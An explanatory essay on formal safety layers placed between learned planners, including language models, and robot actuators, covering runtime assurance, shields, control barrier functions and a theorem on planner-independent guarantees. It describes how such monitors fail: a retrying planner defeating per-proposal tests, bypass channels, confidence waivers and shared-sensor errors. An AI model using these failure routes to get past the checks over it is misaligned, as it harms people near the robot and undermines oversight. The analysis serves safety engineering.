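# What a formal safety layer guarantees when the planner above it is unreliable

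## How a safety layer under a planner works, and what its theorem assumes

A safety layer sits between a robot's planner and its actuators (motors, brakes, grippers) and passes, changes or replaces commands to keep a stated safety property true. The planner proposes what the robot should do next. Engineers used to write planners by hand as search or optimisation programs. They now often use a language model, or another model that learns its behaviour from data, and nobody can bound how often such a model errs or how badly. A common remedy is to leave the model unchanged and put a much simpler program beneath it that engineers can prove something about. Every such proof rests on assumptions about the robot and its surroundings, and the layer's value depends on those assumptions.

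### From instruction to motor command

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined robot told to find a cup, wash it and put it in a given place. Cameras, joint encoders and touch sensors take measurements, which perception software uses to estimate which object is the cup, where its handle is and whether the gripper holds it. A model selects an action based on these estimates and the instruction. A controller computes the commands to carry it out, and the actuators apply them to the robot's body. The sensors then measure the result, and the cycle repeats.

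Learned models can be used at different levels of this chain. PaLM-E, one of the systems in the survey by Gao and colleagues, uses a single language model to process text requests, camera images and readings of the robot's physical state. Vision–language–action models such as OpenVLA output robot actions directly. A language model may be several steps above the motors, choosing among ready-made skills, or immediately above the controller.

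*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) finds that in much of the recent research, the language model acts as a slow supervisor over a fast conventional controller. Every few seconds or minutes, the model sets parameters such as a target position, a limit or a mode. The controller uses those parameters and the current state to compute commands at millisecond rates. The last parameters stay in force between calls, and they are already stale when they arrive because the model computed them from measurements taken before inference. A robot moving at 2 m/s travels two metres during one second of inference, so something faster than the language model has to stop it for a pedestrian. Du and Chan therefore pass all of the model's outputs through runtime safety filters before execution.

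Du and Chan's survey also models each output of the language model as an ideal value plus an error δ, and assumes a function β such that the probability of an error larger than ε is at most β(ε). If control engineers had β, they could use standard tools to work out how far a wrong answer can disturb the robot's motion. They lack β for a language model that takes open-ended instructions, and a safety layer lets them work without it.

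### Specifications, temporal logic and the safe set

A proof of safety needs a specification, which is a formal statement of what counts as a violation. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the technical notion of safety to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on program correctness. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, whereas a liveness property requires that something good eventually does. Safety layers enforce safety properties, many of which a robot can satisfy by never moving.

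Many specifications use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always, never or eventually happen. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes sequences of discrete events. It extends ordinary true-or-false logic with the operators G ("always"), F ("eventually"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give an example with two facts, r and g, each of which may be true or false at any step. Xg holds when g is true one step later. The formula r ∨ Xg holds when r is true now or g is true one step later, and G(r ∨ Xg) requires this at every step. Signal temporal logic (STL) expresses similar requirements for continuous quantities such as distance. For example, G(d ≥ 0.3) means that the distance d never falls below 0.3 m.

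Alshiekh and colleagues call a specification a safety specification if every violation occurs within finitely many steps and no continuation can repair it. One example is "the water in the tank never falls below one litre". Another is "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds", although checking it requires some memory of past steps. Enforcement during operation can work because a layer that prevents every irreparable sequence of steps also prevents every violation.

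A system can satisfy its specification now and still be unable to avoid violating it later. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that satisfies the specification now, from the safe set, which contains the states from which the controller can keep satisfying it. In their example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because it cannot stop in time.

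A slower example makes the boundary exact. A robot drives at v = 2 m/s towards a person who stands still at distance d, and its brakes can slow it at a = 2 m/s². The specification forbids any distance below 0.3 m. Braking from speed v takes v²/(2a), which here is 4/4 = 1 m, so the robot can still comply as long as d is at least 1.3 m. One function expresses this for every combination of distance and speed:

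h = d − 0.3 − v²/(2a)

The value of h is the distance that would remain after a full stop, beyond a 0.3 m safety margin. It is 1.7 m at d = 3 m and zero at d = 1.3 m. At d = 1 m it is −0.3 m, and although the robot is still outside the margin, it will reach the person even under full braking. A layer that applies full braking at d = 1.3 m stops the robot 0.3 m short of the person, whatever the planner outputs. Runtime assurance, shields and control barrier functions are the main ways to determine when the layer must intervene and to make it do so.

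### Runtime assurance: monitor, switch, fallback

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount how the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Engineers now put the same architecture under learned planners, which take the pilot's place as the unverified controller. A monitor tracks the state of the vehicle. When safety is at risk, a switch transfers control from the unverified controller to a fallback, a simple manoeuvre or controller that engineers have verified separately. Hobbs and colleagues call this switching design the Simplex architecture, and use "run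 time assurance" for both it and barrier-function filters.

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a programming framework for robots, specifies when to switch between an unverified controller and a fallback. A monitor runs once every Δ seconds. While the unverified controller is in charge, the monitor computes every state the robot could reach within the next 2Δ under any commands. If any of those states is outside the safe set, the fallback takes over. The monitor looks two periods ahead so that the fallback will run at least once before the robot can leave the safe set. The monitor returns control to the unverified controller once the robot reaches a smaller region from which no commands could take it out of the safe set within 2Δ. Because the calculation covers all possible commands, it requires knowing which commands the unverified controller can issue, but not how that controller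 works.

Suppose that the braking robot's monitor runs every 0.05 s and that the robot cannot exceed 2 m/s. The robot can cover 0.2 m in two periods, so the fallback has to take over at about d = 1.5 m instead of 1.3 m. Switching to a fallback can also make a trip slower, though not as slow as using the fallback alone. On a test course, Desai and colleagues' drone took 10 seconds with an untrusted controller that could cause collisions, 24 seconds with the safe controller alone, and 14 seconds when it switched between them.

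The same drone also has a battery module, whose fallback is to land rather than brake. The module's monitor takes the current charge and subtracts the most that any command could use in 2Δ. If the remainder would not cover a landing from the maximum height the drone reaches, the drone lands.

A monitor also needs a way to recognise the safe set. Engineers can compute the set in advance, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that this may become intractable for complex machines with many state variables. Alternatively, the monitor can use a dynamics model (equations, or a model fitted to data, that predict how the state changes under a command) to simulate the fallback from the state the proposed command would produce. It admits the command if the simulated run breaks no constraint and ends somewhere known to be safe, such as a standstill. With this method, even an unverified program may propose the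 recovery trajectories. If the program fails to find a new safe trajectory, the robot follows the last one that passed the check.

### Shields

A shield is a safety layer that engineers usually compute from a temporal-logic specification and a discrete model of the robot's surroundings. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shields as treating the existing policy as a black box and intervening if and only if a violation would otherwise be inevitable. Most work on shields has concerned reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward signal. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) reviews the method's advantages and drawbacks in that setting.

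Alshiekh and colleagues start with the specification, which an algorithm translates into an automaton, a finite set of states with rules for moving between them. Some of these states are safe. The engineers add a coarse, finite-state model of the environment. The model can leave out a lot of detail, but it must be conservative, meaning that it allows everything the real environment can do. Together, the automaton and the model define a game. At each step the environment moves, the system responds with an action, and the system loses if the game ever reaches an unsafe state. Solving the game gives the winning region, which is the discrete form of the safe set and contains the states from which the system can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does.

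The braking robot's game is small enough to solve by hand. In each half-second step, the robot either holds its speed or brakes, which slows it by 1 m/s. The calculation starts at standstill, where the robot needs 0.3 m, and works backwards. At 1 m/s the robot rolls 0.25 m while it stops, so it needs 0.55 m. At 2 m/s it rolls 0.75 m while it slows to 1 m/s, so it needs 1.3 m, which matches the formula for h. If the robot holds its speed at 2 m/s, it moves one metre before the next decision. The shield can permit this only if 1.3 m will remain afterwards, so it blocks the action at any distance below 2.3 m. Shorter steps would bring this figure closer to 1.3 m but make the game larger.

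A shield can act before or after the planner. In what Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive shielding, the shield gives the planner a list of safe actions to choose from. In post-posed shielding, the planner chooses freely, and the shield replaces the choice only if it is unsafe. Shields handle requirements that depend on earlier events, like the rule about the valve, more naturally than a boundary in space does. They suit continuous motion less well, because someone must first divide it into discrete pieces.

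### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a function of the state, non-negative on the safe set, whose rate of decrease the controller limits so that the system never leaves that set. The function h of the braking robot is one. The underlying mathematics goes back to the 1940s, when Nagumo gave a condition for a system never to leave a set: wherever h is zero, h must not be decreasing. That condition applies only on the boundary, and a controller that reacted only there would have to intervene abruptly. The modern version, which Ames and colleagues set out, limits the rate throughout the safe set:

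L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

Here x is the state (for the robot, its distance d and speed v) and u is the command (its acceleration, which is negative when it brakes). The dynamics model has the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where ẋ is the rate of change of the state, f describes how the state moves when the command is zero, and g describes how the command changes that motion. L_f h(x) is the rate at which h changes because of f alone, and L_g h(x) is how much each unit of command adds to that rate, so the left side is the rate of change of h. On the right, the engineer chooses the function α, which must be strictly increasing and zero at zero. As a result, h can fall quickly far inside the safe set, where it is large, but only slowly near the boundary, and not at all at h = 0.

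To be a control barrier function, h has to leave some command available that satisfies this inequality in every state where the controller will use it. Given such an h, the layer solves a small optimisation problem at every control step. With u_plan for the command that comes from above:

choose u to minimise ½‖u − u_plan‖², subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

The solution is the admissible command closest to the planner's. If u_plan already satisfies the inequality, it passes through unchanged. Because the constraint is linear in u, the problem is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly enough for real-time control. Ames, Xu and colleagues developed the approach with cars in mind in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016).

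For the braking robot, the distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate u, so L_f h = −v and L_g h = −v/a. With α(h) = 10h, in units of metres and seconds, the inequality becomes an upper limit on acceleration: u ≤ a(10h/v − 1). At 2 m/s this is u ≤ 10h − 2. Three metres from the person, the limit is 15 m/s², far more than the motors can deliver, so the filter leaves the planner's commands unchanged. At d = 1.5 m the limit is zero, so the robot may no longer accelerate. If it is still moving at 2 m/s at d = 1.4 m, the filter requires at least 1 m/s² of braking, and at d = 1.3 m the full 2 m/s². A gentler choice, α(h) = h, would start to slow the robot at 3.3 m. With either choice, a robot moving at 2 m/s must brake fully from 1.3 m, and α affects only how early and how smoothly the filter acts.

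Finding h is the hard part. The obvious candidate here, d − 0.3, fails because acceleration affects the distance only through the speed. L_g h is therefore zero, and the inequality does not constrain the braking command. Subtracting v²/(2a) fixes this. Ames and colleagues describe a general recipe that produces the same term. ItPicks a fallback manoeuvre, follows it from the present state, and sets h to the smallest margin along the way. For a robot that brakes fully, the smallest margin occurs at standstill and equals d − 0.3 − v²/(2a). The barrier function is thus built from a fallback, like the one used in runtime assurance. Ames and colleagues also describe exponential control barrier functions, which handle constraints that the command affects through more intermediate steps.

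### The theorem and its premises

In the version of Ames and colleagues, the theorem for barrier functions runs as follows. Let h be a control barrier function for the model, with a gradient that does not vanish on the boundary of the safe set. Then any controller that satisfies the inequality and varies smoothly enough with the state keeps the system in the safe set for all time, provided that it starts there. Desai and colleagues prove a result of the same shape for their switch, and a winning strategy in a safety game has it by definition. Carried over from the model to a physical robot, each of these becomes a conditional:

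If the robot starts in the safe set and the five premises below hold, no sequence of planner outputs can make it violate the specification.

A premise is a condition that must hold in the world for the theorem to apply.

1. The specification is correct. The mathematics works equally well for a wrong specification, and a layer that faithfully keeps 0.3 m will do so even where people needed a metre. This premise connects the formal statement to the harm that people meant to exclude. Hobbs and colleagues file the matter under validation, the question whether engineers built the right system, as opposed to verification, whether they built the system right.

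2. The dynamics model is valid. The figure of 1.3 m presupposes brakes that deliver 2 m/s² and a person who stands still. Hobbs and colleagues state the condition bluntly: when a real system deviates significantly from its model, guarantees from the model are invalid. A model may instead include a range of possible disturbances, in which case the premise is that reality stays within the range. For a shield, the premise is that the discrete model really is conservative.

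3. The state estimate is accurate. The layer computes h from what the perception system reports, while the person stands at the true distance. Desai and colleagues assume outright that the drone's state estimators are trusted and accurate within bounds. Their obstacle map is also complete and known in advance.

4. An admissible command or a fallback is always available. The optimisation must have a solution that the actuators can carry out, or else a verified fallback must stand ready. It must also be ready in time. In 104 hours of simulated flight, Desai and colleagues counted 34 crashes, and in every one the monitor had switched correctly but the computer did not run the safe controller soon enough. They believe that a real-time operating system would prevent such crashes.

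5. No path leads from the planner to the actuators around the layer. In the drone software, the monitor enables the output of either the unverified controller or the safe one, and never both. A second channel to the motors, such as a maintenance interface that accepts commands from the planner, would put those commands outside the theorem. An off switch has a similar effect. Pilots can turn Auto GCAS off, which Hobbs and colleagues report was important for winning their trust, and while it is off it protects nobody.

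The trusted base consists of every component and person whose error can cause a violation even though the theorem is correct. For the braking robot, it includes the people who chose 0.3 m, measured the brakes, and designed the connections to the motors, as well as the brakes, the distance sensor, and the software that interprets the sensor's readings. It also includes the safety layer's code and the processor and scheduler that run it, because the theorem is about an algorithm rather than the program the robot runs. The planner is outside the trusted base as long as it cannot bypass the layer and does not supply any of the layer's own inputs, such as the specification or the state estimate.

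## The case that safety no longer depends on the planner

Researchers on runtime assurance have long held that if the planner is outside the trusted base, engineers can replace it without redoing the safety argument. On this view, the safety argument depends only on the layer, and the planner determines only how well the robot does its job. Hobbs and colleagues make the general claim that an assured layer keeps the whole system safe regardless of the controller above it. Verifying the layer does not get harder as that controller grows more complex, and engineers need not verify it again when the controller changes. The idea is older than language models and began as a way to upgrade industrial software.

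### Simplex and the problem of upgrades

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department found a way to improve yield and demonstrated it on a pilot plant, but the factory never adopted it. The software change was small, but the technician who wrote the control code had left, and the last attempt to modify that code had shut down the whole process. Plants and armed forces kept outdated computers for the same reason. A new controller might be better, but one bug in it could stop production or injure someone.

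The standard protection against computer faults was to run identical copies of a program on several machines and follow the majority. This protects against a broken machine but not against a software bug, because every copy has the same bugs. It also creates what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old majority outvotes them, and if they upgrade a majority, the new version controls the plant even when it has a bug.

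The Simplex architecture avoids the paradox by letting the old and new controllers behave differently, as long as both satisfy the same requirements. These requirements cover only the controller's inputs, its outputs and the state of the plant, which are all externally observable, so a program of any internal design can qualify. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, demonstrated the architecture on a standard semiconductor manufacturing process, with engineers introducing upgrades while the system ran. Sha generalised the idea in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes the result as a technique for combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of the first and gains the features of the second.

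Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have a slow program, Bubble Sort, that they have proved correct, and a fast one that they cannot verify. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or change any. When it finishes, a simple check runs through the list once to confirm that the items are in order. If the check fails, or the fast program takes longer than promised, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead. The final list is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that even a person could take the fast program's place.

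The trick works because checking a sorted list is much easier than producing one. A robot's commands are harder to check, since there may be no way to tell whether a command is the right one. Sha's answer is to let the layer execute a command of unknown quality if the simple controller can still handle the resulting state. His practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the conditions in which the secondary one can keep it stable.

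Engineers still have to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the switching software, that the simple controller runs on time, and that it works correctly under every fault they have planned for. They do not have to verify anything about the complex controller. But Sha and colleagues assumed in 1995 that the plant's state is observable, which is easier to arrange for a chemical process than for a robot among people.

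### Ground-collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

Auto GCAS, which recovered the unconscious F-16 student in 2016, is an in-service test of this view, since nobody can verify a pilot. The system continuously predicts the aircraft's trajectory and compares it with a terrain profile built from onboard elevation data. Thuloweit reports in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the roll and pull-up begin the instant the predicted trajectory touches the profile. The fallback manoeuvre is the same whatever the pilot was doing, with a pull of about five times the force of gravity.

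According to Shapiro in *Point of Recovery*, the system must first do no harm, which rules out any manoeuvre beyond the limits of the aircraft or pilot. Second, it must not interfere with low-level flying, close formation or combat. Preventing collisions comes third. This order of priorities explains why the system acts so late.

Shapiro reports that the developers completed 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credits the system with saving 11 pilots and 10 aircraft since it entered service on F-16s in 2014, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, gives a higher count of 13 pilots and 12 aircraft in *Auto GCAS*. The head of the company's Israeli division repeated those figures in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*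 (2026), a report that Israel will fit the system to its own F-16s. The US Navy will install it on Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. The system addresses controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot fatalities to these accidents.

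The system depends on its inputs instead of on the pilot. AFRL lists GPS and a digital terrain database as inputs, and Lockheed Martin also lists data on the aircraft's performance. A wrong position or a gap in the database could therefore make the system fail even though the manoeuvre is sound. It also prevents only collisions with the ground. AFRL attributes about 24 percent of F-16 losses to mid-air collisions. A combined system that would prevent both kinds of collision still lacked a suitable data link between aircraft when AFRL described it.

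The count of saves is good evidence that a fixed fallback can rescue a vehicle from a controller that has stopped working altogether. It is weaker evidence about how often the fallback fails, because it leaves out the times the system should have acted and did not. The flight tests are better evidence of the failure rate. They recorded no failures in 1,670 recoveries. If those recoveries were independent and typical of service, that result is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 1 in 560. At that upper limit, the system would still be excellent for a pilot who may never need it, but a planner that needed rescuing ten times a day would average one failed recovery every eight weeks.

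The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that the system saved the pilots' lives in two further incidents over a Nevada training range, but that both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with the recovery. The record thus supports the claim for pilots, who rarely err and want to survive. To extend it to a planner with no known error rate, engineers need an argument that holds for every planner.

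### Why checking one proposal at a time fails

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) determines when a safety guarantee is independent of the planner, which it treats as a "generator" of proposals that may be a language model or anything else. The paper is a draft preprint, marked version 0.5, with definitions and proofs but no experiments. The classic Simplex analysis considers one controller that issues one command at a time, but a language model can produce many candidates and try again after a refusal. Wan and colleagues show that this breaks a common way of building the safety layer.

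In that design, the layer applies a statistical test to each proposed action. It may score the action with a learned model, simulate it many times with random disturbances, or test a hypothesis about the sensor data. Engineers calibrate the test so that the probability of admitting an unsafe action is at most α, for example 5 percent.

Suppose that a robot faces ten doorways, all too narrow for it. The layer judges each doorway from its own noisy width measurement and wrongly admits a narrow one 5 percent of the time. The planner proposes the first doorway, the layer refuses, the planner proposes the second, and so on until the layer admits one. If the measurement errors are independent, the probability that the layer correctly refuses all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The robot therefore drives at a doorway it cannot fit through with probability 0.40. With 50 doorways the probability is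 0.92. In general it is

1 − (1 − α)^k

for k independent tries, which approaches certainty as k grows. The planner need not be malicious or even poor. It only has to keep trying, which is how engineers commonly run such models.

These numbers depend on the errors being independent. If the errors always coincide, for example because one miscalibrated camera measures every doorway, retrying adds no risk. Without any assumption about how the errors are related, the worst-case risk after k tries is kα, capped at 1. With α = 0.05, that is 0.5 after ten tries and 1 after twenty. Wan and colleagues therefore claim only that a 5 percent test for each proposal does not give a 5 percent guarantee for the robot, not that retrying always increases the risk.

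Limiting the number of tries does not solve the problem either, because a planner can compare a thousand options internally and submit only one. If the planner and the layer use the same camera, glare that makes a narrow doorway look wide will cause both to misjudge it, and the planner will tend to propose that doorway.

### Certifying a whole set of actions

The remedy is for the layer to certify a set of actions, Â, that are all safe, so that the planner can pick any of them. Wan and colleagues call an action viable if executing it keeps the specification satisfied and leaves the fallback able to work. The layer fails at a given step if Â contains even one action that is not viable in the true state. They use the term "setwise soundness" for control of the probability of this failure.

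In the doorway example, Â contains every doorway whose measurement passes the test. Before the planner proposes anything, there is a 40 percent probability that Â contains a doorway the robot cannot fit through. Retrying only makes the planner more likely to find it. Reducing each test's error rate to about 0.5 percent would lower the probability for all ten doorways to 5 percent. The planner could then retry any number of times on the same measurements without raising that probability.

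A control barrier function already defines such a set, because its inequality separates the admissible commands from the rest. For the braking robot at 2 m/s, the set is every acceleration up to the limit 10h − 2. Suppose the sensor reports a distance of 1.6 m but could be wrong by 0.1 m either way. The limit would be 2 m/s² at 1.7 m and zero at 1.5 m. The true distance could be anywhere in this range, so the layer certifies only commands that are admissible throughout it. The robot may brake or hold its speed, but it may not accelerate.

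Theorem 1 has two parts. The first concerns a single step:

worst case over all planners of P(the robot executes a nonviable proposal) = P(Â contains a nonviable action)

"All planners" here includes planners that could not exist. Such a planner may have access to the true state of the world, every sensor error so far and the contents of Â, and it may coordinate its choices over time. A guarantee that holds for such a planner also holds for one that retries, picks the best of many samples, receives an update or attacks the layer.

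The robot executes a proposal only if it is in Â, so if it executes a nonviable one, Â must contain a nonviable action. The left side therefore cannot exceed the right. Conversely, a planner that knows the true state and Â can propose a nonviable action whenever Â contains one. The worst case then equals the right side, so no weaker condition on the layer's tests would give the same protection against every planner. This result applies to admitting nonviable actions, not to accidents, because a nonviable action lacks a guarantee of recovery but may still turn out harmless.

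The first direction depends on the premise that nothing can bypass the layer, which Wan and colleagues call the no-bypass rule. Whenever a proposal is outside Â, the robot uses the fallback. If the planner can write directly to the motors with probability p, the robot executes nonviable actions at a rate at least p times the rate at which the planner produces them, and nothing limits the planner's rate. The rule also prevents the layer from using unverified content from the planner to calculate Â, unless that content is already in the layer's own record of past observations and executed actions.

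The second part of the theorem extends the result from one step to a whole run. It adds a design-time certificate, which engineers complete before the robot operates. This is an argument that the specification will hold as long as the robot executes only viable proposals, or engages the fallback when no earlier step has gone wrong. A violation then requires that the certificate was wrong or that Â contained a nonviable action at some step. The probability of a violation is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities of these failures, whatever the planner does.

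### What each term of the risk bound covers

Wan and colleagues split the layer's failures into errors about the state and errors in the calculation that admits actions. For a run of T steps, this gives

P(violation) ≤ Γ + Σε_t + η

where Σε_t is the sum of ε₁ to ε_T. None of the terms refers to the planner.

Γ accounts for errors in perception. At each step the state estimator reports a set of possible states, such as every distance between 1.5 and 1.7 m, and Γ is the probability that the true state falls outside the reported set at any time during the run. The people responsible for the sensors and estimation software have to justify this number, which must apply to all the measured quantities together. If a state has 13 independent components and each interval contains the true value 95 percent of the time, all 13 are correct only 51 percent of the time. Sometimes a small Γ is impractical,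 as when the robot cannot tell apart states that require different actions, the case addressed by the paper's second theorem.

Γ also has to hold for every planner, a condition engineers could easily miss when they replace one. Some methods set the interval widths from recorded runs with a particular planner. A new planner may take the robot into rooms or lighting that those runs did not include, where the sensor errs more often. Wan and colleagues therefore do not consider such calibration sufficient by itself. Fixed bounds on the sensor error, if true, avoid this problem because they do not depend on how the planner chooses its actions.

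The term ε_t is the probability that, at step t, the layer's admission calculation certifies an action that is not viable in at least one state the estimator considers possible. Whoever designs the layer is responsible for this error. If the layer tests actions by random simulation, ε_t is positive at every step, and the terms add up over time. At 20 decisions a second, there are 72,000 terms in an hour.

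The remaining term, η, covers the design-time certificate, which is the responsibility of the engineers who modelled the robot and verified its fallback. It is the probability that the robot violates the specification even though every admitted action was viable according to their analysis and every use of the fallback met its conditions. For the braking robot, this would include the chance of a disturbance too large for the brakes to absorb. For the classic Simplex architecture, Wan and colleagues get a bound of η alone, because the Simplex analysis assumes that the layer knows the state exactly and switches by a fixed rule.

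### Deterministic admission, and the danger of a confidence waiver

A designer can make every ε_t zero by having the layer calculate Â without random sampling and ensure by construction that every action in Â is viable across the estimator's whole set of possible states. The bound then becomes Γ + η. The braking robot's layer meets both conditions by calculating the acceleration limit from the shortest possible distance. Wan and colleagues conclude from this result that, as a general design principle, the state estimate should be the only statistical object in the loop and the admission calculation should be deterministic.

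The principle requires a calculation whose result engineers can prove, such as checking that one set lies inside another. Where such a proof is available, engineers only have to do it once, when they build the layer, though a bug in the code that performs the calculation would still undermine the guarantee. Determinism alone is not enough. A trained neural network that scores proposed actions also gives the same output every time for the same input, but nothing in its construction ensures that the actions it approves are viable.

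The planner can still make suggestions to a layer of this kind. In an example from Wan and colleagues, the layer keeps only the actions in its certified set that the planner has also suggested. This can shrink the set but can never add an unsafe action to it, so the guarantee still holds.

The guarantee fails if a rule waives the check when the planner reports high confidence, even if the planner has usually been right when confident. The theorem covers every planner, including one that always reports maximum confidence and so would never be checked. With the waiver, no bound below 1 on the probability of admitting a nonviable action holds for all planners. An engineer could try to justify the waiver by measuring how reliable a particular planner's confidence is, but the safety argument would then depend on that measurement, and so on that planner, and would need revision with every update.

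### What a new planner changes

If a layer meets these conditions, engineers can retrain, update or replace the planner without a new safety argument, as long as they don't change the state estimator, the admission calculation or the fallback. They can even do so in the middle of a run, because the bound holds for every sequence of proposals. This makes the view attractive in practice, because developers update language models far more often than anyone could recertify a whole robot, and the theorem identifies which parts need certification.

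The planner still determines whether the robot is useful. If its proposals often fall outside Â, the robot keeps rejecting them and using its fallback, and a bad enough planner would leave it standing still. More accurate sensors can let the layer accept more proposals. If the braking robot's distance reading of 1.6 m were accurate to 0.05 m instead of 0.1 m, the shortest possible distance would be 1.55 m, and the layer could permit an acceleration of up to 0.5 m/s² where it previously permitted none. This doesn't make the robot less safe, as long as the reported range contains the true distance.

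Hobbs and colleagues are more cautious. They present runtime assurance as a way to increase confidence in safety, not as a substitute for having some confidence in the controller. This is compatible with the bound of Wan and colleagues, which covers even the worst planner. If Γ and η are small, the robot is safe even with that planner. If either is larger than engineers believe, a planner that seldom proposes anything dangerous will expose the error less often. The planner's quality then affects safety, though even a bad planner cannot push the risk above the true value of the bound.

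The theorem also applies only to robots with a single safety layer on the path to the actuators. A robot with separate layers for its wheels and its arm would need a new analysis, because whether one layer's decisions are safe may depend on what the other has allowed.

Wan and colleagues take the viable actions and the design-time certificate as given, and say that computing them is outside the paper's scope. For the braking robot, the theorem assumes that someone has already chosen the 0.3 m margin and established that the brakes deliver 2 m/s². Brake wear can make the second figure wrong without any change to the software. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that Simplex itself has this problem, because a physical failure can change the system's dynamics so much that the original design no longer works.

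## The case that trust has only moved, and the reply that moving it is the point

Brake wear can make a theorem's premise false even though the theorem itself is still true, and critics of formal safety layers think such failures are typical. The risk bound of Wan and colleagues has no term for the planner, but it has terms for perception and the layer's design, and someone has to justify their values. If justifying them is as hard as bounding the planner's errors, the layer has only moved the problem from the planner to perception and the layer's design.

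### A verified guard on a learned model

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, start from the principle that any system acting in the world needs a model of it. For a simple control system, engineers write the model as equations, and sensors supply its current values directly. A self-driving car has to build much of its model while it drives. Software trained on examples works out from camera images and laser scans where the road, other vehicles and pedestrians are.

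Engineers can put a guard (Bloomfield and Rushby's word for a safety layer) over the software that chooses a car's actions, and verify the guard by traditional methods. The guard simulates each proposed action against the car's model of its surroundings. If a pedestrian is missing from that model, the guard will approve driving through the spot where she stands.

Their longer report, Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), divides the model into a domain model and a local model. The domain model covers how things move, including braking, tyre friction and human reaction times, and people can write and check it. The local model covers what is currently around the car, for which the car depends on learned perception. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that if the guard shares the planner's learned local model, engineers can verify the guard but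 cannot assure it. They hold that assurance requires a justified claim that failures will stay below a stated rate.

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. Its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing her classification between vehicle, "other", bicycle and unknown, so it never established a trajectory for her. A guard that relied on her trajectory would have had no trajectory to check, even if engineers had proved the guard correct. Bloomfield and Rushby add that this car combined its sensors unusually badly. Newer cars do it better, but nobody knows how to assure those methods either.

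Testing alone cannot show that a system meets a very low required failure rate. Commercial aircraft must have no more than about one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. If engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without failing, it has about an even chance of running another n hours without failing. Supporting the aircraft figure this way would take around 115,000 years of testing. Aviation needs far less testing because engineers also examine the design. If that examination makes them 95 percent confident that the system has no faults, n failure-free hours support a prediction of about 10n more. Engineers can't examine a large neural network this way because nobody understands in enough detail how its weights produce its outputs.

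Bloomfield and Rushby call this the dependability perspective. They contrast it with a "trustworthiness" perspective, in which careful training, analysis and testing justify some trust in learned components. They accept that practical systems will fall between the two.

### False premises and the word "guarantee"

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues more broadly against proposals to prove that AI systems are safe in the physical world. He mainly argues that a proof applies to a system of symbols. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the lander's software would not make it fail. The proof did not cover the landing itself or a short circuit in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so even perfect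 software would leave the other 80 percent.

Dickson also points out that a buyer might check every line of a proof and still not know whether the machine they received matches the one it describes, with the same wiring and no manufacturing defects. He concludes that guarantees about physical systems would need intensive and continuous inspection.

The critics charge that the premises may be false, and separately that the word "guarantee" hides those premises from the people who rely on them. A manufacturer could be guilty of either without the other. It could sell a robot whose guarantee rests on sound premises and never mention them, or it could print doubtful premises on the first page of the manual.

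The braking robot's layer assumes brakes that deliver 2 m/s², but on a wet floor they might deliver only 1 m/s². The layer would still start full braking 1.3 m from the person, and the robot would hit them at about 1.2 m/s. Better evidence about wet floors would answer the first charge. The second charge concerns the warehouse manager, who reads "guaranteed collision-free" and has no reason to keep the floor dry. She would have a reason if the claim read "Guaranteed collision-free on dry floors, with brakes tested to 2 m/s²."

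Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, has proposed renaming the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" is mathematicians' shorthand for "setting aside". Researchers would state their assumptions openly and measure progress by how far they could reduce them. This answers the second charge but not the first, because listing an assumption doesn't make it true.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

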